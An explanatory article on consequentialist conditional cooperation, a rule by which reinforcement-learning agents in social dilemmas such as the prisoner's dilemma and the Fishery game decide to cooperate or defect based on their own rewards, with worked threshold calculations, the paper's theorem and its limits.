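# Conditional cooperation judged by outcomes and learned estimates of cooperative payoffs

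## Social dilemmas and the problem of an unseen partner

Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) is a rule for deciding when to keep cooperating with a partner whose actions are partly or wholly hidden. The agent adds up its own rewards and estimates what it would have earned by then if both sides had cooperated. It cooperates as long as its total stays above a threshold set somewhat below that estimate. Otherwise it defects, pursuing its own gain to the partner's detriment. The rule is called "consequentialist" because the agent relies only on its own past rewards, not on what the partner did or intended.

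Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed the rule in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* in October 2017, when both worked at Facebook AI Research. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. They designed it for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high numerical reward. The problem comes from game theory and is older than deep reinforcement learning.

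### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

In a social dilemma, people can do well by cooperating, but each of them has a reason to cheat. The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs depend on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
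|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, partner 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

A player gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If both players therefore defect, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs also satisfy a second condition, that twice 3 is more than 5 plus 0. This makes steady cooperation the best the players can do together, since players who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 each per round.

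If the players meet repeatedly, defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds. Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy that has this effect. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds against such a player, cooperating throughout earns 30. Defecting throughout earns 14, which is 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 25. The only way to beat 30 is to know which round is the last and defect only then, which earns 32.

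The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the 1980s by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and then a second with 63, in which Axelrod did not tell the players how long the games would last. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the five properties that Axelrod believed explained this success. A player using tit-for-tat never defects first, defects in response to defection, returns to cooperating when the partner does, and does not try to outscore the partner. The strategy is also easy to understand and program.

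Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, a paper whose first version preceded the one on CCC, point out that a player can explain tit-for-tat to a partner, who has good reason to cooperate if they understand and believe the explanation. The program is also very short. In the Fortran code that survives from the second tournament, one line sets the next move equal to the partner's last one. Axelrod's set-up gave every entry six numbers: the partner's last move, the player's own last move, the turn number, each side's running score, and a random number. Tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move, whereas a CCC player in the same tournament would ignore that move and use its own running score and the turn number.

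Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original code and the payoffs in the table above. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. The field favored tit-for-tat because the entrants knew the result of the first tournament and many had written programs that worked well with it. Tit-for-tat lost its lead when the researchers added a 1% chance that a move would be reversed, and several programs produced by automated training came out on top in a field of 272 strategies. The first tournament is harder to check because its code is lost. *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod-Python software library, reports that tit-for-tat typically does not win the re-creation, possibly because the rebuilt programs differ from the originals.

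Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when noise makes one of them defect. In the next round the other defects in return, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then swap moves every round, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, until another accident breaks the pattern. That accident may just as easily lock them into mutual defection, at 1 each, as restore cooperation. The same sequence starts if a player mistakes the partner's cooperation for defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich call tit-for-tat error-correcting, which is true when the partner keeps cooperating through the retaliation, but not when both players strictly follow tit-for-tat.

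Borufsen's program handled noise better than tit-for-tat did. It mostly copied the partner's moves, but every 25 turns it also calculated how often the partner had cooperated, and it switched to defection if the partner looked random or hostile. It therefore pooled evidence over many rounds before judging the partner. The program had other safeguards, including ways out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation, so its ranking alone doesn't show how much pooling helped. A CCC agent also pools evidence over many rounds, but it uses rewards instead of moves.

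### When cooperation takes many steps

Tit-for-tat requires a player to see what the partner did and to know what that action will lead to. The prisoner's dilemma meets both requirements automatically. Peysakhovich and Lerer treat these requirements as the strategy's weakness, and they built a small game, Fishery, that does not meet the first.

Two agents walk about on opposite shores of a lake, catching fish by stepping on them. Young fish appear at random on either side and swim across to the other, where they are mature. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it and a mature fish is worth 3. An agent cooperates by leaving young fish alone so that they reach its neighbour fully grown, but it is tempted to catch everything. Taking a young fish gains the agent 1 and deprives the neighbour of a possible 3. Neither agent can see across the lake, so neither can copy what the other does.

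Even with a clear view, it would be hard to say which move was the defection, because a step to the left is neither cooperative nor selfish in itself. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue that cooperation in such games is a property of a whole course of behaviour and often comes in degrees. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam that earns nothing itself. Two hits remove the other player for a while, which leaves more apples for the shooter. Leibo and colleagues measured how often each player fired and counted low rates as cooperation and high rates as defection, though the cut-offs were a matter of choice.

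They then took behaviours learned where apples were plentiful or conflict did little harm, and others learned where apples were scarce and conflict did great harm, played them against each other, and recorded the payoffs. The resulting table resembled the one above and had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma therefore remains in the longer game, but the choice is between two ways of playing, and an observer has to watch for some time to tell which one a player has adopted.

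### The terms of reinforcement learning

Researchers describe games of this kind with a handful of standard terms, and Fishery can illustrate most of them.

A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and both players' actions, and a reward for each player. In Fishery, a state is the positions of both agents and every fish, and the actions are steps in the four compass directions. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

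A reward is the number a player receives at a given step, such as 3 for a mature fish. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's behaviour to increase the rewards it collects over time.

Partial observability means that a player receives only an observation, which may leave out some of the state or some of the partner's actions. In Fishery, for example, the agent can see only as far as the middle of the lake. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats partially observable games as the general form and fully observable games as a special case.

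A policy gives the probability of each action for every observation. For example, a policy could be described in words as "walk towards the nearest mature fish, and step around young ones", but in practice a neural network represents it. CCC uses a cooperative policy that aims to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting policy that aims to maximise only the player's own.

A value function gives the reward a player can expect from a given state when both players follow given policies. Peysakhovich and Lerer define it as a long-run average per step. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards a player receives, the value is the limit of the expected average

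(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ) / t

as t grows without bound. For two players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the value is 3. Many other papers, including the authors' earlier one, add up rewards and give later ones less weight.

The Q function gives the total payoff a player can expect after taking a particular action now and following the given policy from then on. Suppose the policy is to always cooperate, the partner plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate, and only the next three rounds count. If the player cooperates now, the payoffs are 3, 3 and 3, for a Q value of 9. If the player defects now, they are 5, 0 and 3, for a Q value of 8.

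In self-play, agents learn by playing against copies of themselves or against each other, without human opponents or recorded games. Two untrained Fishery agents might start by wandering at random and, over many games, learn to repeat whatever tended to bring in fish.

A rollout is one simulated play of the game with fixed policies. A developer can estimate how much fish two cooperative agents catch in 200 steps by averaging the totals from a hundred rollouts.

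Two obstacles can keep self-play from producing reciprocity unaided. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that an agent which reacts only to the current screen cannot reward earlier cooperation, because the screen doesn't show it. Even with memory, selfish learners can settle into an outcome where both players always defect. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained cooperative and selfish behaviour separately and wrote the rule for switching between them by hand. CCC has the same design, but it remembers only one number, the agent's own reward so far.

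### Judging a partner by results

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the rule. Suppose a player sees only their own payoffs and sets the threshold at 2.5 a round, below the 3 that mutual cooperation would bring. After ten rounds, the threshold is 25. If the partner cooperated nine times and defected in round ten, the player has 27 and keeps cooperating. If the partner defected in rounds nine and ten, the player has 24 and defects in round eleven. If the partner cooperates in that round, the player collects 5, which raises the total to 29 against a threshold of 27.5, and the player goes back to cooperating.

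This example is easier than the real problem in one respect. A cooperating player who receives 0 knows at once that the partner defected, because no other combination of moves gives that payoff. In Fishery, an empty stretch of water might mean that a neighbour is greedy or that few fish happened to appear. The total reward over a long period is better evidence of defection than a single reward, since luck tends to even out and the effect of steady overfishing doesn't. But the agent may put up with a defector for some time before the total makes the defection clear. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an earlier rule by the same authors, avoids that wait by judging each of the partner's actions by its predicted effect, but it has to see those actions.

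Recent work in this line often lets agents observe their partners. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, describe agents that also switch between a cooperative and a defecting policy, using a mechanism adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich. Each agent learns only from its own rewards, on the ground that access to another agent's rewards is often unrealistic. But every player observes the full state, and each agent trains a model of its partner on the partner's recorded actions. Learning from one's own reward is therefore a weaker restriction than CCC's, under which an agent's own reward is also its only evidence about the partner.

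CCC requires an estimate of the payoff from mutual cooperation, which the agent compares with its own payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table shows that this benchmark is 3 times the number of rounds. In Fishery, it depends on how often fish appear, how they move, and how skilfully two cooperating agents would catch them, so the developer has to estimate it by training policies and running simulations. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but applying it to Fishery requires a number produced by neural networks and a simulator. If a CCC agent starts to defect, its partner may have defected first or the estimate may have been too high, and the agent's own records look the same in both cases. How easy the rule is to inspect and verify therefore depends at least as much on the learned estimate as on the rule's wording.

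## How the rule is built from trained policies and simulated games

An agent that plays Fishery by this rule needs a cooperative policy, a defecting policy and, for every step of the game, a threshold to compare its own total with. Peysakhovich and Lerer obtain all of these from self-play and a simulator, as follows:

1. Train two pairs of policies by self-play. In one pair, each player's reward is its own payoff. In the other, it is the sum of both players' payoffs.
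2. When the real game begins, start k simulated games between two cooperators and k between a cooperator and a defector. Advance them all by one step whenever the real game advances.
3. At each step, rank the agent's reward totals in the cooperative games and take the q-th percentile from the bottom. Take the mean of its totals in the games against a defector.
4. Set the threshold to (1 − α) times the percentile plus α times the mean.
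5. Follow the cooperative policy if the agent's real total is above the threshold, and the defecting policy otherwise.

### Training the two behaviours

A Fishery agent trained selfishly gets no reward for leaving a young fish to its neighbour. Prosocial training counts both players' rewards, so the agent gets 3 if the neighbour later catches the fish fully grown. Over many games, selfishly trained agents learn to catch everything, while prosocially trained agents learn to leave the young fish alone.

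Lerer and Peysakhovich had already used this procedure for amTFT. They point out that prosocial training is in theory the easier half. Both players maximize the same quantity, as if a single learner controlled them, so the usual convergence guarantees apply. Two selfish learners may never converge, because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. If they do converge, then apart from errors in the networks they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own policy. CCC relies on this equilibrium because otherwise a partner might do better by playing differently against the agent's defecting policy.

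Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of Fishery agents, using 40,000 games. Each agent's network takes in the 5 × 5 grid on its own side of the lake and outputs a probability for each move. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a network to predict future reward, and use the prediction to evaluate each action. These methods failed to produce prosocial policies in Fishery, and Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect this was because each agent can't see the other half of the lake. An agent sees no fish both after eating a young fish and after letting one swim across, so the network has to make the same prediction in both cases, even though the pair can still expect a reward of 3 only in the second. They therefore used a simpler method, which compares the outcomes of whole games and makes the actions from the better ones more likely.

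Prosocial training can be useful without a rule for switching policies. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied games with a safe option and a cooperative one, where cooperation gives a high payoff if everyone attempts it but a low payoff to anyone who attempts it alone. Making a single agent care about its partners' rewards raised the chance that the group would settle on the good outcome. This is not enough in a social dilemma, where a selfish partner gains by exploiting a prosocial agent, so a CCC agent also has a defecting policy to fall back on.

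Lerer and Peysakhovich chose to define cooperation as maximising the sum of the payoffs in symmetric games, but they note that a developer could use a different objective, such as one that penalises unequal payoffs. This choice affects the threshold as well as the policy. If the highest sum in some game came from giving one player nearly everything, the other player's cooperative payoff estimate would be low, and a CCC agent in that player's position would keep cooperating for very little.

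### From simulated games to a threshold

The simulated games supply the two figures in the formula

Tₜ = (1 − α) × Cₜ + α × Eₜ

where Tₜ is the threshold at step t, Cₜ is the low percentile of the cooperative totals, and Eₜ is the average total of an exploited cooperator. All the totals belong to the player in the agent's own position. With a slack (α) of 0, the threshold would equal the percentile. With a slack of 1, it would equal what an agent earns on average by cooperating with a defector.

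Peysakhovich and Lerer ran 32 games of each kind. In Fishery they set q to 0.1 and α to 0.05, so Cₜ was roughly the fourth-lowest of the 32 cooperative totals, and the threshold was one-twentieth of the way from Cₜ to the exploited average. The simulated games start afresh and match the real game only in step number. The agent could not copy the real game's positions into them, because it cannot see across the lake.

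The following invented figures use the same settings but only ten games of each kind. They give the agent's total in each game after 100 and after 400 steps. Agents that perfectly follow the cooperative policy catch only mature fish, so every total is a multiple of 3.

| Simulated game | With a cooperator, step 100 | With a cooperator, step 400 | With a defector, step 100 | With a defector, step 400 |
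|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 117 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 33 | 120 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 108 | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 135 | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 24 | 96 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 42 | 147 | 3 | 27 |
| 7 | 27 | 114 | 15 | 36 |
| 8 | 36 | 129 | 9 | 24 |
| 9 | 21 | 102 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 33 | 123 | 3 | 33 |

With ten games, the bottom 10th percentile can be taken as the lowest total. (Some software interpolates between the lowest two and gives a slightly higher figure.) At step 100 the lowest cooperative total is 18, from game 3, and the exploited totals average 6. The threshold is

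0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 6 = 17.4

At step 400 the lowest cooperative total is 96, now from game 5, and the exploited totals average 24. The threshold is

0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 24 = 92.4

An agent with a real total of 21 at step 100 cooperates, because 21 is above the threshold of 17.4, even though it has earned less than in most of the cooperative simulations. If its total is 90 at step 400, it defects, because the threshold is now 92.4. Another agent defects at step 100 with a total of 15 and cooperates at step 400 with a total of 98. Its low total at step 100 may have been bad luck with an honest neighbour, in which case the defection was a false alarm. While defecting, it caught young fish, which helped bring its total back above the threshold.

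The formula gives odd results in the first few steps. If the lowest cooperative total is still 0 and the exploited games already average 0.3, the threshold is 0.015, and an agent will defect until it catches its first fish. Slack lowers the threshold only once the percentile exceeds the exploited average, and that may take a while if rewards are rare.

### Choosing the percentile and the slack

A CCC agent with a perfectly cooperative partner can still earn less than the average of its simulations. Peysakhovich and Lerer give three reasons. The partner's cooperative policy may differ from the one in the simulations, because two networks trained separately rarely end up the same. For example, a neighbour might leave young fish alone but clumsily block their way now and then. The starting state may be unfavourable, and a short game leaves little time to make up for it. Finally, the rewards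 are partly random, as when few fish happen to appear.

The simulated games vary in starting state and luck, but not in partners, because the same pair of trained cooperators plays every game. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's tournament, agents met partners they had never trained with. The margin below the average therefore has to be wide enough for unfamiliar partners too, but the simulations do not show how wide that is.

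Lowering q or raising α lowers the threshold, as long as the percentile exceeds the exploited average. The agent then raises fewer false alarms but misses more defections. In the example, replacing the 10th percentile with the median at step 400 (taken as the fifth-lowest total, 117) would raise the threshold to 112.35, and three of the ten cooperative games would fall below it. Keeping the 10th percentile and raising the slack α to 0.5 would lower the threshold to 60. The agent would still catch a neighbour who took every fish, because no exploited total is above 36, but it would miss one who overfished some of the time and left it with 70.

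When q is 0.1, more than a tenth of cooperative games fall below the percentile at some point. About a tenth are below it at any given step, but the agent makes the comparison at every step, and a game that is above the line at step 100 may be below it at step 150. The slack somewhat reduces the share of games with a false alarm, and a false alarm need not last, since the agent resumes cooperation once its total recovers. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's sample games for the Fishery settings, the agent's total stays mostly above the threshold with a cooperator and soon falls mostly below it with a defector.

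In short games, almost all of the rule's tolerance comes from the percentile q, while in very long games most of it comes from the slack α. Suppose a cooperating agent has an independent one-in-ten chance at each step of catching a mature fish worth 3. After 100 steps its expected payoff is 30, and the 10th percentile is about 11.5 lower. After 10,000 steps its expected payoff is 3,000, and the 10th percentile is about 115 lower. The game is a hundred times longer but the margin for luck is only ten times wider, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The margin from the slack grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game. If exploited agents average 5 after 100 steps and 500 after 10,000, a slack of 0.05 lowers the threshold by a further 0.7 in the short game and 119 in the long one. The long-run guarantees use a simpler threshold that has α but no percentile.

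These settings also affect how a partner might behave if it knew them. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) examined this for a related method in which agents go on learning after deployment and watch each other's actions. The agent compares a cooperative and an uncooperative explanation of its partner's behaviour many times on resampled data. In the main experiments, it punished the partner when about 95% of the comparisons favoured the uncooperative explanation. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates this test and acts selfishly only when it predicts that the test will not detect it. The exploiter ended up cooperating, apparently because it came to predict that defection would be punished. They nonetheless treat the test's sensitivity as a strategic choice. A partner who knew CCC's α could similarly overfish just enough to keep the agent's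 total above the threshold. The loss would be small at α = 0.05 and considerable at α = 0.5.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe a version with two thresholds, for games in which cooperation takes several steps. In their illustration, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching may stay in the middle and earn nothing. To prevent this, the agent uses a larger slack for leaving cooperation than for returning to it. With slacks of 0.2 and 0.05 in the example above, an agent at step 400 would stop cooperating if its total were below 81.6 and start again if it were above 92.4. With a total of 90, it would keep following its current policy.

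In either version the agent can only cooperate fully or defect fully. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls this a significant limitation, because neither policy may suit a partner who cooperates partially. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) describes an alternative in which the agent has policies with many degrees of cooperation, uses another trained network to detect the partner's degree, and responds with a slightly higher one. The objection holds for any single step but is weaker over a long game, because a CCC agent whose total hovers around the threshold will alternate between its two policies and so cooperate part of the time. However, the proportion depends on the threshold and on luck, and is not chosen to suit the partner.

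### Simulating during play or in advance

The rule runs 32 simulated games of each kind alongside the real one, so each real step requires a step in 64 two-player games, or 128 decisions by the trained networks. A Fishery game of 1,000 steps, the length used in the tournament, requires 64,000 simulated steps.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mention that a developer could compute the threshold once, for the longest game of interest, and reuse it in every later game. This works because the step number is the only part of the real game that affects the simulations. For Fishery, the result would be a list of 1,000 numbers. During play, the agent would look up the number for the current step and compare it with its own total. A developer can't run amTFT's simulations in advance, because they start from the current state of the real game and the partner's latest action.

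Computing the threshold in advance also makes it steadier. The fourth-lowest of 32 totals varies noticeably between batches of simulations. If each agent runs its own batch, two agents with identical policies and rewards can have slightly different thresholds, and one may cooperate where the other defects. A developer can run thousands of simulations beforehand and give every agent the same curve. However, the curve describes the game as it was when the developer simulated it. Running the simulations during play has the same problem unless someone also updates the simulator and the policies.

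### What the agent needs before and during play

CCC's modest demand for information applies only once the real game has begun:

| | Before play | During play, with live simulations | During play, with a stored threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own observations and rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The partner's rewards | Yes | No | No |
| A simulator and policies for both players | Yes | Yes | No |

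The developer has to know what the partner values before play, because the cooperative policy is trained on the sum of both players' rewards. This is easy in Fishery, where the developer wrote the rewards for both players, but it would be harder with a partner that someone else built. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that this kind of prosocial training depends on a signal that is rarely available outside simulation.

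One proposal is for each agent to learn to predict its own rewards and then apply that prediction to what it sees other agents do. If a mature fish is worth 3 to one agent, it predicts that the fish is worth 3 to its neighbour too. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in three games. In two of them, some agents must pull a lever that lowers their own reward or clean a river for the benefit of all, and the best of these agents did as well as agents that received the others' true rewards. In Commons Harvest, the game most like Fishery, agents have to leave apples unpicked so that more will grow. There, the agents with the true rewards earned more in total, although nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The method could remove the need for the partner's rewards in CCC's training, but the agents still have to see one another's observations and actions while they learn.

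Morri and colleagues similarly avoid using the partner's rewards, and they train both policies during play. Their agent estimates how good a situation is for its partner by applying its own Q function with the roles reversed. It adds this estimate to its own expected payoff to learn the cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn the defecting policy. The defecting policy is therefore harsher than CCC's, because it aims to reduce the partner's payoff as well as raise the agent's own. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation brings the pair 6 per round, an agent trained this way against a selfish learner reached an average of 5.99. It needed no prior training, but unlike a Fishery agent, it could see its partner's actions.

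## What has been proved, and what the proof leaves out

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove one theorem about CCC, for an idealised version of the rule in which the agent knows the true long-run payoffs and compares its average reward per round with a single fixed threshold. They show that if the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the payoff of mutual cooperation. If the partner holds the agent's average below the threshold, the partner ends up with no more than the payoff of mutual defection.

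Neither half covers a partner who defects only occasionally, or one who also follows CCC. Both cases are simple enough to work out in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma calculations below apply the rule from Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper to the same payoffs as before, but they do not come from the paper.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let ρ(X, Y) be a player's long-run average reward when that player follows policy X and the partner follows policy Y, and let C and D be the cooperative and defecting policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, ρ(C, C) is 3, ρ(C, D) is 0, ρ(D, C) is 5 and ρ(D, D) is 1. The threshold is

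T = (1 − α) × ρ(C, C) + α × ρ(C, D)

where the slack α lies between 0 and 1. For the prisoner's dilemma this comes to 3 × (1 − α), or 2.85 with the slack of 0.05 from the Fishery experiment. The agent follows C if its average is above T, and D otherwise. In the examples below it cooperates in round one, when it has no average yet.

The proof needs five assumptions, which have to hold for both players:

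| Assumption | In symbols | In the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ergodicity | For any pair of policies X and Y, the average reward tends to a fixed ρ(X, Y) from any starting state | Two cooperators average 3 |
| A genuine dilemma | Some policy X has ρ(X, C) > ρ(C, C) | 5 is more than 3 |
| Interchangeable cooperative policies | If (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) both maximise the joint reward, so does (X′, Y) | There is only one way to cooperate |
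| A defecting pair in Nash equilibrium, worse for both than cooperation | ρ(X, D) ≤ ρ(D, D) for every X, and ρ(D, D) < ρ(C, C) | 0 is less than 1, and 1 is less than 3 |
| Mixing in defection never hurts against a cooperator | ρ(C+D, C) ≥ ρ(C, C), where C+D follows C at some steps and D at others | Any mixture earns at least 3 |

Reward ergodicity rules out games in which chance permanently fixes the payoffs at the start. Suppose a lake is either rich or poor in fish and stays that way. On a poor lake, an agent's rewards would fall below a threshold calculated for an average lake, however well its neighbour behaved. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that in such a game the agent could look at the ratio of the two players' rewards or the difference between them, since a poor lake affects both equally. But then the agent would have to know what its neighbour earns, which CCC otherwise doesn't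 require during play.

In the theorem, a policy depends only on the player's current observation. Players who react to earlier moves may have no fixed long-run average, even in the prisoner's dilemma. *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2016) gives the example of two tit-for-tat players, whose average depends on their opening moves.

The assumption of interchangeable policies excludes coordination problems. Two boats might do equally well fishing opposite ends of a lake, whichever boat took which end, but badly if both went to the same end. Each crew could then be fully cooperative and still get in the other's way. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such games to future work.

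### Why the two halves hold

In the proof of the first half, "Cooperation Wins", the partner is assumed always to follow the cooperative policy. The agent's long-run average is then at least ρ(C, C), whatever mixture of C and D it plays, by the last assumption in the table. Because ρ(C, C) is more than the threshold T, the agent's total exceeds the total it needs, T times the number of rounds, by a growing margin. If T is 2.85, for example, an agent that earns 3 a round gains 0.15 each round and is 150 ahead after 1,000 rounds.

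The second step is to show that an agent with a large enough lead will probably never fall below the threshold T again. If both players cooperated forever, then for any small probability ε there would be a number of rounds t₀ after which the agent's average stayed above T, with probability at least 1 − ε. Rewards are bounded, so the agent can lose only a limited amount in those first t₀ rounds. If its lead exceeds that amount, it will probably stay above the threshold throughout. In that case it never defects again, and both players average ρ(C, C) from then on. Each step can fail with probability at most ε, so the result holds with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and ε can be as small as one likes.

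Peysakhovich and Lerer give the necessary lead as t₀ × r, where r is the largest possible size of a reward. This is slightly too small, because the total the agent needs also rises by T each round. A lead of t₀ × (r + T) is enough, and the rest of the argument still holds because the first step provides a lead of any size.

The first step also assumes that a CCC agent has a long-run average reward against a cooperator. The ergodicity assumption guarantees this only for policies that depend on the current observation alone, but a CCC agent's behaviour also depends on its accumulated reward. This gap matters little when the partner always cooperates, but a great deal when two CCC agents play each other.

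The second half, "Defecting Doesn't Pay", has a shorter proof. Suppose the agent's average settles at a value below T. Then from some round onward it is always below T, so the agent always follows D. Because the defecting policies form a Nash equilibrium, the partner can then average at most ρ(D, D), which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.05, a partner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after.

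Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that CCC makes cooperation a better long-run strategy than defection for the partner in any ergodic game. This is true if "defection" means keeping the agent's average payoff below the threshold, but a partner can also defect without pushing it that low.

### Partners who exploit the slack

Suppose the agent always cooperates and its partner defects in a fraction f of the rounds. The agent averages 3 × (1 − f). The partner gets 5 instead of 3 whenever it defects, so it averages 3 + 2f. If f is 0.05, the agent averages 2.85 and the partner averages 3.10, which is more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation.

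The partner has to time its defections carefully, because the agent cooperates only while its average is strictly above 2.85. If the partner cooperates for 20 rounds, defects in round 21 and then defects in every twentieth round after that, the agent never retaliates. Its total is 60 after round 21, when it needs more than 59.85, and 117 after round 41, when it needs more than 116.85. Its average falls towards 2.85 but always stays above it, so the second half of the theorem doesn't apply. If the partner started defecting one round earlier, the agent's total after round 20 would be 57, an average of exactly 2.85, and the agent would defect in round 21.

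In general, a partner can defect in a fraction α of the rounds and average 3 + 2α, which is the most that any partner can get out of a CCC agent in the long run. Constant defection is a much worse plan for the partner unless the slack is very large:

| Slack (α) | Threshold, and the agent's average when exploited | Partner who just uses up the slack | Partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
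| 0.05 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 4.33 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.50 | 4.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 4.80 | 3.80 |

The last column changes once the threshold falls below 1, the payoff of mutual defection. With α = 0.9 the threshold is 0.3. Against a constant defector, the agent cooperates in round one and gets 0, which is below the threshold, so it defects in round two. It then gets 1, which raises its average to 0.5, so it cooperates again. In the first ten rounds it defects only in rounds two, five and eight. Its total is then 3, and the partner's is 7 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 38. The same proportions continue after that, so the agent cooperates in 70% of rounds and the partner averages 3.8 per round.

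Whenever T is below 1, an agent facing a constant defector earns T by defecting in a fraction T of the rounds and cooperating in the rest. The partner averages

5 × (1 − T) + 1 × T = 5 − 4T

This equals the 3 from full cooperation when T is 0.5. Since T is 3 × (1 − α), the break-even slack is α = 5/6. With more slack than that, even a partner who defects in every round does better than one who always cooperates. The theorem allows any α between 0 and 1, and both halves remain true at 0.9. The second half does not apply to this partner because the agent's average stays at the threshold, not below it.

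A further guarantee in the paper also needs a limit on α. Peysakhovich and Lerer state that if the partner learns the response that is best for itself in the long run, the agent still averages at least ρ(D, D). But in the prisoner's dilemma, when the slack α is above 2/3, the partner's best response leaves the agent with an average below 1, the payoff of mutual defection. A developer could prevent this by keeping the threshold above that payoff.

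At the small slack that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, the possible loss is modest. The agent would lose 5% of its cooperative payoff, and the partner would gain a little over 3%. A neighbour in Fishery would also find it harder to stay just within the limit, because it can't see the agent's total. A later paper, *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020), aims for a stronger guarantee. Its algorithm is a "learning equilibrium" in repeated symmetric games, meaning no player can raise its long-run score by switching to a different algorithm while the others keep using it. Two CCC agents are not in such an equilibrium, because either could gain by switching to a policy that uses up the other's slack.

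### When both players follow the rule

Two CCC agents with α = 0.05 start by cooperating, and each gets 3 a round, which is above the threshold of 2.85. If one of them defects once by accident in any of the first five rounds, both end up defecting forever. If the accident happens in round six or later, they return to full cooperation.

The table gives the totals of A and the other player, B, for a slip in round five and for a slip in round six. A player needs more than the total in the second column to cooperate in the next round.

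| After round | Total needed | Slip in round 5: A and B | Slip in round 6: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.40 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| 5 | 14.25 | 17 and 12 | 15 and 15 |
| 6 | 17.10 | 17 and 17 | 20 and 15 |
| 7 | 19.95 | 18 and 18 | 20 and 20 |
| 8 | 22.80 | 19 and 19 | 23 and 23 |

In both cases the slip puts B below the threshold, so B defects in the next round. A is well above the threshold and cooperates, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. The two players are now level, but each has earned 5 over two rounds where mutual cooperation would have brought 6. Their allowance, which grows by 0.15 a round, must cover that loss of 1. It is too small after six rounds, at 0.90, but large enough after seven, at 1.05. A slip from round 21 on doesn't lead to retaliation, because by then B's allowance covers the full loss of 3.

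Once both players are below the threshold, they can't get back above it by following the rule. For both to be above it, their combined average must be more than 5.7 a round. The pair earns 6 from mutual cooperation, 5 from one-sided defection and 2 from mutual defection, so only mutual cooperation can raise their combined average above 5.7. But neither player will cooperate until its own average is back above the threshold.

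The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its first half assumes a partner who follows the cooperative policy in every round. If A were such a partner except for an accidental defection in round one, B would defect in rounds two and three while A cooperated. B would then have 10, above its threshold of 8.55, and would cooperate from then on. But a CCC agent in A's position stops cooperating after round two, when it has 5 and needs more than 5.7. Two CCC agents therefore average either 3 each or 1 each in the long run, depending on whether an accident happened early on.

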